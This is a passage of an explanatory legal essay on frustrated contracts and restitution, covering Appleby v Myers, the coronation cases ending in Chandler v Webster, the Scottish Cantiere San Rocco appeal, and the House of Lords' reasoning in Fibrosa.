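The £419 claim was already for a quantum meruit, the value of the builders' work rather than the agreed price. English judges of the time generally explained such claims by an implied promise to pay. That explanation defeated the builders' claim, because Myers had expressly promised to pay once the whole was complete, and a court could hardly find that he had also made an implied promise to pay for part. Lord Kenyon had given the same reason in Cutter's case, calling it an axiom that the law implies no contract where the parties have made an express one.

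Blackburn J said the builders could recover only if they finished the work, showed that Myers was to blame for its being unfinished, or showed that the two sides had made a fresh contract. He compared them with a shipowner whose vessel is disabled partway through a voyage. The shipowner is excused from delivering the cargo but earns no freight for the distance covered, unless the parties make a new agreement to pay a proportion of it.

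Lawyers now usually treat restitution as a duty that the law imposes on someone who has received a benefit, whether or not he promised to pay for it. On that view Cutter's widow had a fairly good claim, because Powell's ship had the benefit of Cutter's seven weeks of work as second mate. The builders would still have faced the objection that Myers had nothing left, and Blackburn J described their work as having "perished".

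### How the terms of payment change the result

An obligation is severable when the parties have divided the work into parts and each part earns its own price. Listing separate prices does not divide an obligation if nothing is due until all the work is complete. isurv's *Appleby v Myers*, a summary from an information service for surveyors, describes a contract that set specific prices for particular portions of the machinery but made them payable only when all the work was complete. LawTeacher's *Appleby v Myers* (2019) puts payment at the end of the two years of repairs, which would have left the builders at risk for even longer.

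Suppose that the £459 had covered three machines priced at £200, £159 and £100, and that the fire came when the builders had finished the first two and half of the third. The common law gives a different result for each way of arranging payment:

- The whole price is due when all three machines are running. The builders get nothing, as in the real case.
- Each machine's price is due when that machine is running. The builders can claim £359, because both debts arose before the fire. They get nothing for the half-built third machine, which is a small entire obligation of its own.
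- Myers must pay £250 when the first machine is in place and £209 at the end. The builders can claim £250, although they have done considerably more than £250 worth of work.
- The parties have said nothing about completion and have only agreed that the builders will do the work. The builders can claim a reasonable sum for all of it, including the half-built machine, on Blackburn J's account of the usual arrangement.

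The builders have done the same work each time, and the fire has left Myers with the same ruins. A customer who insists on paying at the end usually wants to stop the contractor from leaving the job half done, but the same term also makes the contractor bear the loss from a fire that neither of them was thinking about. An indivisible contract could also hurt the payer. In *Whincup v Hughes* (1871), an apprentice's father tried to recover part of a premium and failed.

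### The American rule for a building that burns

Most American courts would have given Appleby's firm something. In *Carroll v. Bowersock* (Supreme Court of Kansas, 1917), a contractor agreed to put a reinforced concrete floor into an existing warehouse for $1,825. The owner was to pay in four instalments, starting with $600 when the footings and reinforcing steel were in place. After about three weeks, a fire destroyed the warehouse without fault on either side. The contractor had finished the footings but had laid very few of the floor rods, so it seems that even the first instalment was not yet due.

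The trial judge awarded the contractor $698.09, roughly what he had spent on the work. The Supreme Court reversed this and sent the case back for a new calculation. Burch J, like Blackburn J, refused to invent a warranty that the building would survive. He also thought the owner's insurance payout was irrelevant, since the owner had bought the policy before the contract and it covered only his own property. The contractor could not recover money just because he had spent it, because the owner has to pay only if he has received a benefit. For example, if a contractor delivers timber specially cut for a house and the house then burns, he cannot charge the owner for the timber.

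A burnt warehouse gives its owner no benefit in the ordinary sense, so Burch J looked at the position just before the fire. He used a test from *Young v. Chicopee*, a Massachusetts case about a bridge that burned during repairs. Under this test, the owner is liable for contract work that had become so much a part of the structure that, but for the fire, he would have benefited from it as the contract intended. The contractor in *Young* could not recover for timber he had spread along the bridge but not yet built in, even though the contract had required him to have at least half the material on site before he started.

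This test split the Kansas contractor's bill:

| Work or material | Could he recover? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting away and removing the old floor | Yes | The owner already had the cleared space he had contracted for |
| Concrete footings | Yes | They had become part of the warehouse |
| Wooden forms for columns and floor | No | They were temporary and he would have removed them |
| Steel rods for columns and floor | No | He had wired them together but not attached them to the building |
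| Supervision and use of tools | In part | Only for work that had become part of the warehouse |

The rods mattered a good deal because the trial judge had allowed $248.63 for steel. Johnston CJ dissented on the upright rods, which he thought were already part of the building. The majority answered that the contractor could have removed them without damaging the warehouse. If the contractor had poured the concrete a day before the fire, the owner would have had to pay for the rods.

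The owner objected that footings were worthless to him without a floor. Burch J replied that they would have served him as the contract intended if the warehouse had not burned. Calling this a benefit is slightly generous, since the owner never got any use from them. The test seems to work better as a rule about risk, with the contractor bearing the risk of loose materials and the owner that of whatever has become part of his building. Appleby's firm had made almost exactly that argument about property, and Blackburn J had rejected it.

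The rule does not protect a contractor whose new house burns before he finishes it, because he can start again and his contract still binds him. Burch J distinguished a Kansas bridge case for the same reason. In that case, frost had ruined a newly laid concrete floor, and the contractor had to bear the cost because he could still lay another.

Once a court has identified the work the owner must pay for, it has to decide how much that work is worth. In *Tripp v. Henderson* (Florida, 1947), the court quoted two measures: the reasonable value of the work and a proportionate share of the contract price. Suppose clearing the old floor and laying the footings made up a fifth of the cost of the Kansas job. A proportionate share would be $365. If the contractor had bid low and the same work would normally cost $450, reasonable value would give him $85 more and spare him part of the loss from his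 low bid.

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential but non-binding summary of American law, adopts the majority rule for work on an existing structure. In *After Frustration*, Goldberg (2011) describes the Restatement's general approach as favouring restitution with some concern for reliance, but he thinks the rule is wrong and that parties who write their own terms reject it. The rule does avoid the harsh result in *Appleby v Myers*, where builders who had almost finished were paid nothing. But it also makes an owner who has just lost his building pay for improvements that burned with it, even though the contractor could have insured them.

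## The coronation cases and Chandler v Webster: money paid in advance

Many people in London lost money in 1902 because they had agreed to pay in advance, unlike the builders in *Appleby v Myers*, who lost because they had agreed to be paid last. Edward VII was to be crowned on Thursday 26 June, with processions through London that day and the next and a naval review at Spithead, the anchorage off Portsmouth, on the 28th. Owners of buildings along the route let their front rooms at high prices, and shipowners hired out vessels for the review. Then the King fell ill with an abdominal abscess, and early on 24 June the public learned that the ceremonies would not take place on the planned days. He was crowned on 9 August.

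Hirers who had paid wanted refunds, and owners who had not yet been paid wanted payment. Lawyers call the resulting lawsuits the coronation cases. They were harder than *Taylor v Caldwell* in one respect, because the rooms and ships still existed. The judges had to decide whether the postponement had ended each contract and, if so, what should happen to the money.

### Why the cancellation ended one hire but not another

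Paul Krell went abroad in March 1902 and left his solicitor to let his rooms on the third floor of 56A Pall Mall. On 17 June C. S. Henry saw a notice in the window offering a view of the coronation processions. The housekeeper told him how good the view would be, and he agreed to take the rooms for £75. The contract, made in two letters dated 20 June, gave him the rooms for the days but not the nights of 26 and 27 June and did not mention the coronation. Henry enclosed £25 and promised to pay the other £50 on 24 June. When no procession took place, he refused to pay the £50, and Krell sued for it.

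The Court of Appeal's *Krell v. Henry* (1903) is the leading English case on frustration of purpose, in which both sides could still carry out the contract but an event has removed their shared reason for making it. Krell's counsel had some good arguments against recognising this doctrine. They argued that Henry could still have used the rooms on both days, and that the risk of a cancellation had passed to him because Krell had lost the chance to let them to anyone else. If Henry was excused, they said, every owner in Krell's position would in effect insure his customers against disappointment. They also relied on Henry's agreement to pay before the day, since people who pay in advance usually accept some risk.

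Henry's counsel relied mainly on the price. He said that it was equivalent to many thousands of pounds a year (about £13,700, on the figures), and that nobody would pay that for a third-floor flat without a procession to watch.

Vaughan Williams LJ gave the main judgment, in Henry's favour. English courts had already extended the doctrine somewhat beyond cases where something had perished. In *Nickoll v Ashton* (1901), for example, a contract for the sale of goods had ended because the ship it named to carry them was delayed. Krell argued that this reasoning covered only conditions the parties had written down. Vaughan Williams LJ thought the court could also look at the circumstances both parties knew about. He asked what the foundation of the contract was, whether the event prevented its performance, and whether the event was one the parties cannot reasonably have had in mind when they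 made the contract. The notice in the window and the talk with the housekeeper showed that Krell was offering a view of the procession, so the procession was the foundation of the contract for both parties.

In Krell v Henry, Vaughan Williams LJ did not want to excuse everyone whose plans had gone wrong. He gave the example of a cabman who agrees to drive a passenger to Epsom on Derby Day for £10. If the race is called off, the contract stands, because any other cab would have done as well. The passenger could also still insist on being driven to Epsom, whereas Henry could not have insisted on having the rooms if the King had died before the coronation.

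Neither reason is quite convincing. Plenty of other windows in Pall Mall would have suited Henry. Whether he could have insisted on the rooms after the procession was postponed depends on whether the contract had ended by then, which is the question the court had to decide. The distinction seems more convincing if it depends on what the owner was selling. Krell had advertised a view of the procession and priced the rooms accordingly, while a cabman sells a journey, even if he charges more for it on a busy day.

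Romer LJ agreed with the result "with some doubt". He wondered whether the parties had failed to think of a cancellation, and whether Henry had taken that risk. His doubt was fair, since the King was sixty and a postponed ceremony is not hard to imagine.

Vaughan Williams LJ reached the opposite result in the naval review case. According to LawTeacher's *Herne Bay Steam Boat Co v Hutton* (2018), Hutton had agreed in writing to take the steamship *Cynthia* on 28 and 29 June. He meant to carry passengers to Spithead. The price was £250, with £50 down and the balance payable before the ship left Herne Bay. After the review was cancelled, he neither used the ship nor paid the remaining £200.

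In *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton* the Court of Appeal held that the contract still bound Hutton. Vaughan Williams LJ said that Hutton had two objects, to show people the review and to take them round the fleet. Those were his own purposes, and the review was not the foundation of the contract. The fleet was still at Spithead, and people could still see it.

The more persuasive explanation for the difference is that Hutton could still get a good part of what he had bargained for, since a cruise round the assembled fleet was still worth something, while a day at a window in Pall Mall was worth very little without a procession. Lawyers sometimes say instead that Hutton was running a business and bore the risk of a poor turnout. That can't be the whole explanation, because Chandler, whose case came the following year, had also hired his room to sell seats in it, and the judges treated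 his contract as frustrated.

### Channell J's rule about the money

*Krell v Henry* did not settle whether Henry could recover the £25 he had already paid. At the trial in August 1902, Darling J had also given Henry judgment for the return of this deposit. But when Krell's counsel mentioned *Blakeley v Muller* during the appeal in July 1903, Henry's counsel promptly gave up the claim to the £25, probably because *Blakeley*, decided that January, had gone against a hirer who wanted his money back.

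The hirer in *Blakeley* had paid in advance to see the procession, and he lost in the Divisional Court, a panel of High Court judges. In *Fibrosa*, Viscount Simon told the House of Lords that the supposed rule about money paid in advance first appeared in *Blakeley*, not in the more famous *Chandler v Webster*.

Channell J divided the money according to when it was payable. The owner could not sue for money due after the cancellation. If money was due before the cancellation, the hirer could not recover what he had paid, and the owner could sue for the rest. Channell J said the parties could have agreed a condition about repayment, but they had not, and the court could not add one for them. The cancellation meant that the contract "was off, not that anything done under the contract was void". It followed that "[t]he loss must remain where it was at the time of the abandonment".

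Yet judges excused hirers such as Henry by adding the same kind of unwritten condition, and Channell J did not explain the difference in the passage that later judges quoted.

He did offer a comparison with shipping, where English law let a shipowner keep freight that a merchant had paid in advance, even if the ship never completed the voyage. But in 1876 Lord Selborne had called this "the peculiar rule of English mercantile law". Merchants had traded under it since the seventeenth century and could allow for it when they agreed a rate or bought insurance, whereas people who hired a window for a royal procession had no such custom.

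The other two judges relied on precedent. Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice, cited *Taylor v Caldwell*, and Wills J cited *Appleby v Myers*. Neither case concerned the return of money. If anything, *Appleby* helps the hirer. If Myers owed nothing because he never got working machinery, a hirer who never got his view of the procession had a fairly good case for owing nothing either, the only difference being that he had already paid.

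*Taylor v Caldwell* was also a doubtful guide, because Darling J had relied on it five months earlier when he ruled that Henry should get his £25 back.

The Court of Appeal nevertheless adopted Channell J's reasoning in October 1903, in *Civil Service Co-operative Society v General Steam Navigation*. The society had paid in advance to hire a ship for the naval review, and it failed to recover the money. Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, read out a long passage from Channell J's judgment and said that he agreed with every word of it. Lord Alverstone sat in this case too.

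### Chandler's room

Four months later a different panel of the court dealt with the point at greater length. Chandler had hired a first-floor room at 7 Pall Mall from Webster for £141 15s, planning to put up a stand and sell the seats. On 10 June 1902 he wrote to Webster to confirm his "purchase" of the room at that price, "which amount is now due". He asked Webster to help sell separate seats, and promised to make up the difference if they did not bring in £141 15s by 26 June. He paid £100 on 19 June, five days before the announcement.

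Chandler sued for the return of his £100. Webster counterclaimed for the outstanding £41 15s.

At the trial, Wright J (Sir Robert Wright, not the Lord Wright who later sat in *Fibrosa*) held that Chandler could not recover the £100. He also held that Webster could not have the balance of £41 15s, because he read the letter as making it payable only after the procession. That reading is understandable, since Chandler had promised to make up a shortfall in the takings, and nobody would know the shortfall until the seats had been sold or the day had come.

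In *Chandler v. Webster* (1904), decided on 4 February, the Court of Appeal ruled entirely for Webster. It held that Chandler had owed the whole sum before the procession became impossible, so he could not recover the £100 he had paid and had to pay the remaining £41 15s.

The result was hard on Chandler, who had to pay the full price for a room from which there was nothing to see. Webster had probably spent very little, since his only duty under the contract, as Lord Atkin later pointed out, was to let Chandler use the room. Although the contract had ended, Chandler owed exactly what he would have owed if the court had decided that the cancellation didn't frustrate it. Hutton, whose contract survived, likewise had to pay for his steamer.

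### Collins MR's argument

Collins MR, who as Master of the Rolls presided over the Court of Appeal, gave the leading judgment. He gave it at once, without taking time to write it. He accepted that Chandler's claim raised "a question of some difficulty", and his reasoning was as follows:

1. Chandler says he paid on condition that the procession would take place. It did not, so he says there has been a total failure of consideration, meaning that he received no part of what the money was for.
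2. The principle of *Taylor v Caldwell* applies when something essential to a contract becomes impossible for reasons outside the parties' control.
3. Under that principle, the contract remains perfectly good until the impossibility is known, and whatever the parties have done under it by then was rightly done.
4. From then on, neither party has to perform any further.
5. If the effect were to leave the contract "wiped out altogether", money paid under it would have to go back as on a failure of consideration.
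6. But frustration does not have that effect. It only releases the parties from further performance.
7. Therefore the doctrine of failure of consideration does not apply, and Webster keeps the money.

Step 7 does not follow from step 6, because step 5 says that money goes back if the contract is wiped out, and Collins MR needed the stronger claim that money goes back *only if* the contract is wiped out. A shop that would be shut on Monday if it burned down on Sunday may be shut even without a fire, because Monday is a holiday. Similarly, Chandler might have had some other ground for recovering the £100 he paid under a contract that had been good until 24 June.

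Romer LJ agreed with Collins MR that money paid in advance could be recovered only if the contract was rescinded from the beginning. Neither seems to have cited authority for that requirement, and the House of Lords rejected it in *Fibrosa*.

The award of £41 15s depended on the same step. If Chandler had no right to recover money he had paid, it made sense to treat the debt due on 10 June as an accrued right that Webster could still enforce. Otherwise there would be little point in making Chandler pay another £41 15s that he could then claim back.

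A narrower defence of the result is that the payment was final. Mathew LJ thought that Chandler had agreed to part with the money whatever happened to the procession. Lord Roche suggested in *Fibrosa* that Collins MR may have had the same thing in mind, partly because he found it hard to believe that so good a lawyer had meant anything else. On that view, Chandler lost because of his own bargain. The words "purchase" and "now due" give this view a little support. But many contracts make part of the price payable early, and an early date alone does not show that a buyer agreed to pay even if he received nothing in return. Chandler's letter did not mention cancellation.

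Collins MR also admitted that the rule was arbitrary, but he kept to it because he thought the courts could not work out with any precision what the parties' rights ought to be.

### How the date for payment decided who lost

In *Griffith v Brymer* (1903), another of the six best-known cases, the hirer did recover his money. The table shows what each hirer had agreed to pay, how much was due before the cancellation, and who ended up with the money.

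| Case | Price and payments | Due before the cancellation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Krell v Henry*: rooms in Pall Mall | £75. Henry had paid £25 and not the other £50 | £25 | Krell kept £25. Henry did not have to pay the £50 |
| *Herne Bay v Hutton*: steamship for the review | £250. Hutton had paid £50 and not the other £200 | £50 | No frustration. Hutton owed the £200, less what the company earned with the ship on the two days |
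| *Blakeley v Muller*: place to see the procession | Hirer had paid in advance | The money paid | Owner kept it |
| *Civil Service v General Steam*: ship for the review | Hirer had paid in advance | The money paid | Shipowner kept it |
| *Griffith v Brymer*: room to see the procession | £100, which Griffith had paid | Not relevant, because there was never a valid contract | Brymer returned the £100 |
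| *Chandler v Webster*: room in Pall Mall | £141 15s. Chandler had paid £100 and not the other £41 15s | £141 15s | Webster kept £100 and recovered £41 15s |

In the four cases where an event ended a valid contract, the owner ended up with exactly the amount that had fallen due before the cancellation. The courts did not consider what the owner had spent, whether he had relet the room for the postponed procession in August, or how much the hirer had lost.

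Henry had written on 20 June that he would pay the balance "On the 24th", and the announcement came early that morning. Vaughan Williams LJ pointed out that Henry had the whole of the 24th to pay, so Krell could not have sued him for the £50 until the day was over, and by then the contract had ended. If Henry had written "the 23rd", he would have owed the full £75. Instead he lost a third of the price of his room, while Chandler, who had hired a room in the same street for the same procession, lost the full price of his.

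A hirer gained nothing by paying late, since Channell J treated an overdue debt like money already paid. Chandler would have been no better off if he had paid Webster nothing. But paying early seems to have been risky. If Henry had enclosed the whole £75 with his letter of 20 June, Krell could have kept it on Collins MR's reasoning, because everything the parties did under the contract before the cancellation was rightly done.

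Vaughan Williams LJ took the principle about accrued rights from *Stubbs v Holywell Railway* (1867), in which a dead engineer's estate could still claim instalments of his pay that had fallen due before he died. That result is easy to accept because the engineer had done the work, so the date an instalment fell due was a fair sign that he had earned it. When a hirer promised to pay on a date in June 1902 for a procession that had not yet happened, the due date was no sign that anyone had earned the money.

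An owner might also insist on an early payment date to make sure that the hirer was serious, to raise money for building a stand, or to put the risk of cancellation on the hirer. Only the last purpose gives the owner much reason to keep the money. Nothing in the two letters in *Krell v. Henry* suggests that anyone chose 24 June, two days before the event, for such a reason. Parties who know the rule can choose the date with it in mind, but the rule hardly existed before January 1903.

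The hirer in *Griffith v Brymer* did better because he made his contract later. On 24 June he agreed to take the room, after the King's doctors had decided to operate but before he or Brymer had heard. Wright J held that the contract was void for mistake, not frustrated, because both parties had assumed that the procession would go ahead when the decision to operate had already ruled that out. The contract was therefore "wiped out altogether", in Collins MR's phrase, and Griffith got his £100 back.

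The distinction is still orthodox, but it had an odd effect on who kept the money. If Griffith had hired the same room from Brymer a day earlier and paid the same £100, he would have lost it, even though in both cases he would have paid for a view that both men expected and seen nothing. Hiring at the last moment protected the hirer, though he could hardly have known that at the time.

Later commercial cases produced similar results on a larger scale. In the *French Marine* case of 1921, charterers paid for a ship monthly in advance, and the government requisitioned her partway through a month. The House of Lords did not let the charterers recover hire for the remaining days. The case differs from Chandler's because the charterers had used the ship for some of the month. Their Lordships also disagreed about the reasons for the result. But the Court of Appeal was still applying *Chandler v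 Webster* itself in 1922, even though one of its members, Atkin LJ, doubted whether any two business people in the world would ever make a contract on such terms.

### The Scottish answer

The House of Lords also heard appeals from Scotland, which has its own law of contract. In 1923 it reached the opposite answer in a Scottish appeal that raised almost the same question as Chandler's.

On 4 May 1914 a shipbuilding company at Trieste, then in Austria, ordered a set of marine engines from the Clyde Shipbuilding and Engineering Company at Port Glasgow. The price was £11,550, payable in instalments. The first, £2,310, was due on signing, and the buyer paid it on 20 May. On 12 August Britain went to war with Austria, the buyer became an enemy, and the contract could no longer be performed. According to Scarborough's *Our Legal Heritage*, the Scottish company had by then made plans and ordered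 some materials but had not started on the engines. After the war Trieste passed to Italy, and the buyer, now an Italian company, sued to recover its £2,310.

The buyer won before a single judge, Lord Hunter, in 1921. It then lost in the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, where Lord Mackenzie dissented. The engine-makers had argued that contract law was the same in Scotland and England, so that when an outside event ended a contract the loss stayed where it fell. They had an excellent case under the English due-date test, because the £2,310 had fallen due three months before the war and the buyer had paid it.

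In *Cantiare San Rocco v Clyde Shipbuilding and Engineering Company* (1923), all five judges in the House of Lords decided for the buyer. The Earl of Birkenhead began with the contract, in which the buyer had agreed to pay for a finished set of engines. Each instalment was a payment towards that set, and the parties had not tied any of them to a particular stage of the work. The makers admitted that their argument applied to the whole £11,550 as much as to the first £2,310, so a buyer who had paid in full would have lost the entire price of engines the makers had not built.

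He then turned to Roman law, from which Scots law had taken its rule centuries earlier. Roman law had an action called the *condictio* for recovering money or property from someone who had no good reason to keep it, whether the reason was missing from the start or disappeared later. The relevant form was the *condictio causa data causa non secuta*, which Lord Birkenhead translated as an action to recover "something given for a consideration which has failed". A standard example is a dowry for a marriage that never takes place. The giver hands it over willingly and the recipient does nothing wrong by accepting it, but the recipient must still return it.

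Lord Birkenhead found the same principle in Scots law in *Watson v Shankland* (1871), where Lord President Inglis, Scotland's senior judge, had said that a person who advances money in return for a future performance is entitled to have it back if the performance fails. None of the earlier Scottish cases dealt with a contract ended by war, but Lord Birkenhead thought war was no different in principle from any other unforeseen event that was neither side's fault.

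*Watson* also weakens Channell J's comparison with shipping, because it concerned freight paid in advance. Scots law treats such freight as an ordinary payment on account, which is repayable, so the rule Channell J borrowed for the coronation cases was not general even in shipping law.

English and Scots law broadly agreed about when a contract ends. A Scottish judge could accept that the contract for the engines had been good until August 1914 and that the buyer had been right to pay in May. But he would then ask whether the makers still had a reason to keep the money, which Collins MR had not asked. In a passage quoted in the case summary *Cantiere San Rocco Sa v Clyde Shipbuilding and Engineering Co*, Lord Dunedin said that the law gives the remedy "not under the contract or because of breach". So the buyer did not need to show that the contract had been wiped out, and the date when the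 payment fell due made no difference.

The House of Lords did not decide whether the makers could counterclaim for what they had spent on plans and materials. Lord Hunter had let them amend their case, apparently for that purpose, and the House restored his order without ruling on the point. Lord Atkin later doubted that Scots law allowed such a counterclaim, and noted that Inglis's own judgment in *Watson* contained a weighty remark against it. A buyer in Scotland could therefore get its money back, and the seller might still have to bear its own expenses.

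The judges in London only had to decide what Scots law was, and most of them were polite about the English rule. Lord Birkenhead declined to comment on the English cases beyond saying that none of them bound the House of Lords. Lord Dunedin said that he was not at all concerned to criticise English law, but that *Chandler v Webster* would have been decided the other way in Scotland.

Lord Shaw, also a Scot, was much ruder. He said the maxim that the loss lies where it falls "works well enough among tricksters, gamblers and thieves", and he was glad that the rule had never been part of Scots law. Scarborough quotes him as noting "a feeling both of uneasiness and of disrelish as to the English rule" in high legal quarters.

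The insult is unfair to Webster, who had done nothing dishonest, but it has some legal basis. Courts often refuse to help either side in a dispute over a dishonest bargain, so whoever holds the money keeps it. That result is easier to justify when neither side deserves a court's help, but Chandler had simply hired a room, paid part of the price, and asked for the money back when the King fell ill.

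Lord Shaw predicted that the House of Lords would one day have to consider the English cases for itself, which it did nineteen years later. Until then, a Scottish manufacturer whose contract was frustrated had to return a deposit that an English manufacturer could have kept.

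## Fibrosa: getting money back when nothing was received

The case that Lord Shaw had predicted arose from a contract of 12 July 1939, in which Fibrosa, a Polish flax company based in Vilna (now Vilnius in Lithuania), agreed to pay Fairbairn Lawson Combe Barbour of Leeds £4,800 for flax-hackling machines, which comb the fibres before spinning. Fairbairn had to deliver the machines to the Polish port of Gdynia three to four months after the parties settled the final details, and to send a skilled fitter to oversee their installation. Fibrosa had to pay £1,600, a third of the price, with its order, and the other £3,200 in exchange for the shipping documents. On 18 July it paid £1,000 of the £1,600.

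Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain declared war two days later. On 7 September Fibrosa's agents in England wrote that delivery was now plainly out of the question and asked for the £1,000 back. Fairbairn refused the next day because "considerable work has been done upon these machines", and suggested reconsidering the matter after the war. The law report says the Germans occupied Gdynia on 23 September, which the Polish legal historian Halberda (2015), in *Fibrosa S.A. v. Fairbairn Lawson Combe Barbour Ltd (1942)*, corrects to 14 September.

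### Why the war clause did not save the contract

Fibrosa sued in May 1940, arguing that the contract was still in force and that Fairbairn had broken it. Clause 7 of the conditions of sale gave Fairbairn a reasonable extension of time if war, fire, strikes or anything else beyond its control delayed dispatch. Fibrosa said the parties had therefore provided for war, which could only suspend the contract. It had also offered to collect the machines at Riga or Leeds instead, according to the headnote of the Court of Appeal's *Fibrosa Spolka Akcyina v. Fairbairn Lawson Combe Barbour, Ltd* (1941). If its argument had succeeded, Fibrosa could have won without attacking *Chandler v Webster*.

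In the House of Lords, Viscount Simon called it "a bad point" to argue that the clause prevented frustration because it mentioned war. The clause allowed a reasonable extension of time, which suits a short delay, but this war was bound to interrupt the contract for a long and unknowable period. It was also illegal for a British company to arrange a delivery to Gdynia while Germany held it, however much extra time the clause allowed. The war had therefore frustrated the contract.

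Tucker J dismissed the remaining claim, for the £1,000, in March 1941, and the Court of Appeal agreed in May. Both thought they were bound by *Chandler v Webster*. MacKinnon LJ said that only the House of Lords could overrule it, and the court hinted that it hoped for a "more civilized rule".

The Lords were free to change the rule because none of the coronation cases had reached them. As Halberda points out, the House treated its own past decisions as binding until 1966. If Chandler had appealed to the Lords in 1904 and lost again, the judges of 1942 would most probably have had to follow his case.

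By the hearing in April 1942, the German army had occupied Vilna too. Fibrosa was therefore probably an enemy company in law, and it could not go on suing without a licence from the Board of Trade. It produced the licence on the second day of argument. Fairbairn's counsel defended *Chandler* as a simple rule that businesses had relied on for nearly forty years. On 15 June all seven judges decided for Fibrosa.

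### A claim outside the contract

Collins MR had reasoned that money paid under a contract can be recovered only if the contract is "wiped out altogether", which frustration does not do. Viscount Simon agreed that Fibrosa's contract had been valid until the war and that Fibrosa had been right to pay in July. But he did not accept that someone who has paid under a valid contract and received nothing must be left without a remedy when it ends.

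His first criticism was that Collins MR had looked for the remedy in the contract. The law allows a claim for the return of a prepayment because of later events, not because any term of the contract requires it. English lawyers call this an action for money had and received, meaning that the defendant has received money that the law now treats as the claimant's.

The coronation judges went wrong by treating a claim for a refund as a claim on the contract. In *Blakeley v Muller* Lord Alverstone had said that neither side could sue on the contract for anything due after the procession was abandoned. Viscount Simon agreed, but the hirer was claiming back money already paid. Channell J had objected that a court cannot add a refund clause to the contract, but that objection does not apply if the duty to refund comes from the general law.

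This approach also avoids guessing what the parties would have agreed about the deposit, which counsel for both sides had tried to do. Viscount Simon thought this tempting but hopeless, because two businesses discussing the point in advance would not have found a simple formula that was fair in all circumstances. He said that where they had agreed nothing, "the law must decide".

A court still has to read the contract to find out what the money was for and whether the parties meant the payee to keep it whatever happened. Viscount Simon gave the example of a cricket spectator who cannot get his entrance money back when rain stops play if he bought his ticket on no-refund terms.

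### Paying for a promise or for machines

Fibrosa also had to show a total failure of consideration. Fairbairn argued that the failure was not total, because in contract law a promise can itself be consideration. Fairbairn had promised on 12 July to supply the machines and was bound by that promise until the war released it, so on this argument Fibrosa had received something for its money.

Viscount Simon dealt with this in his other criticism of Collins MR, saying that "consideration" has two meanings. A promise may well be the consideration when a court is deciding whether the parties made a binding contract, but when it is deciding whether someone can recover his money, the consideration is generally the performance of the promise. In the bookcase example, the joiner's promise makes the contract binding, but the customer pays his £300 for a bookcase. Viscount Simon added that on Fairbairn's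 argument nobody who paid in return for a promise could recover the money, and the books contained "endless examples" of people who had.

The distinction is now standard. Evans-Jones and Kruse, two scholars at Aberdeen, describe consideration in contract as what each side gives to make an agreement binding, and in restitution as a kind of condition. But not all the Lords adopted the distinction. Lord Atkin thought the consideration for Fibrosa's money was the promise, and saw no need to use the word in two senses. He thought the promise had totally failed because no goods were or could be delivered. Lord Russell preferred to treat delivery as the consideration, but said that Fibrosa had received nothing on either view.

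Lord Atkin reaches the same result, but his version is harder to use. It's a little odd to say that Fairbairn's promise failed when the law had released Fairbairn from it. Under Viscount Simon's version, a court only has to ask what the payer received.

Fairbairn argued that it had partly performed the contract by working on the machines. The House of Lords rejected this because none of the work had reached Fibrosa. Halberda thinks this was a mistake, because Fairbairn had agreed to make and install the machines as well as sell them, and so had done part of what it promised. He compares the 1998 case *Stocznia Gdańska v Latvian Shipping*, in which a Gdańsk shipyard had ended its contracts for refrigerated ships because the buyers had missed an instalment. The buyers had never received a ship, so they relied on *Fibrosa* to reclaim an earlier instalment. They lost on the ground that they had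 been paying for ships to be built, whereas Fibrosa had only been buying machines.

Halberda finds the two cases too similar for that distinction, and suspects that the judges of 1942 looked at the matter from the buyer's side because any other approach would have prevented a fair result. The distinction works in clear cases. A shop that orders stock to fill a customer's order is only preparing to perform, while a decorator who has painted two rooms out of four has performed in part. Machines built to one buyer's specification don't clearly fit either category. Fairbairn's contract helped Fibrosa because it set a single price for finished machines, which remained Fairbairn's property and at its risk until Fibrosa took up the shipping documents. Lord Porter relied on both points, though he was deciding a slightly different question.

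### Turpentine, railway shares and promissory notes

The judges had many older cases showing that a refund did not depend on wiping out the contract. The most useful was *Rugg v Minett*, the turpentine case that Blackburn J had cited in 1863. The buyer had bought casks at auction and paid part of the price in advance. The sellers still had to top up each cask to an agreed quantity, and it became the buyer's only when they had. A fire broke out when they had filled only some of the casks. The buyer recovered what he had paid for the unfilled ones, although the contract had been valid and the sellers had promised to deliver.

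Viscount Simon gave a simpler example. If a man pays for a horse that will not become his until the seller has had it shod, and the horse dies before then, the buyer can "unquestionably" have his money back.

Lord Porter pointed out that Parliament had put the same rule into the Sale of Goods Act 1893. He had no doubt that Fibrosa could have recovered its £1,000 if an enemy attack had destroyed Fairbairn's machines in Leeds. So since at least 1809 buyers had been able to recover the price under English law when the goods perished, but since 1903 they had been refused a refund when the goods survived and an outside event made the contract impossible to perform. The seller is, if anything, better off in the second situation, because he still has the goods. Viscount Simon could see no valid reason for the difference. This is perhaps the most persuasive argument in the case, because it doesn't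 depend on any theory of what consideration means.

Fairbairn argued that the older cases required a payee to refund money only if he was at fault. Lord Roche answered that nobody had suggested any fault by the sellers in *Rugg*. Lord Wright added *Greville v Da Costa* (1797), where a landowner had to return the purchase money after an order of the Lord Chancellor prevented him from completing a sale. He also cited *Ashpitel v Sercombe* (1850), where an investor got back his deposit on shares in a railway company that never came into existence because too few people subscribed.

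Lord Wright went back to *Moses v Macferlan* (1760) to explain why all these people recovered. According to Quimbee's *Moses v. Macferlan*, a case summary for students, Moses had passed some promissory notes to Macferlan, who agreed to protect him from any liability on them. Macferlan failed to collect on the notes, sued Moses in a local court for small debts despite the agreement, and won. Moses paid and then sued to recover the money. In the text that Trans-Lex's *Moses v. Macferlan* reproduces, the King's Bench considered whether he could use the action for money had and received or had to sue on the agreement.

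Lord Mansfield allowed Moses to use the action and explained its purpose. It covered money paid by mistake, money obtained by extortion or oppression, and money paid "upon a consideration which happens to fail". In each case, "natural justice and equity" obliged the defendant to refund the money. The facts differ considerably from Fibrosa's, because Moses had paid under a court's judgment rather than for a performance that never came. Lord Wright used the case for its list and the idea behind it.

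Lord Wright also needed it to get rid of a fiction. For centuries a claimant suing for money had and received had to allege that the defendant had promised to repay. Usually the defendant had made no such promise, but he wasn't allowed to deny it. Parliament removed the need for the allegation in 1852, yet as late as 1914 Lord Sumner said that such claims rested on "a notional or imputed promise to repay". Lord Wright stressed that Lord Mansfield had spoken of the law implying a debt, not a promise. The law imposes the duty to repay, much as it imposes a duty to pay a tax.

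### When the duty to repay begins

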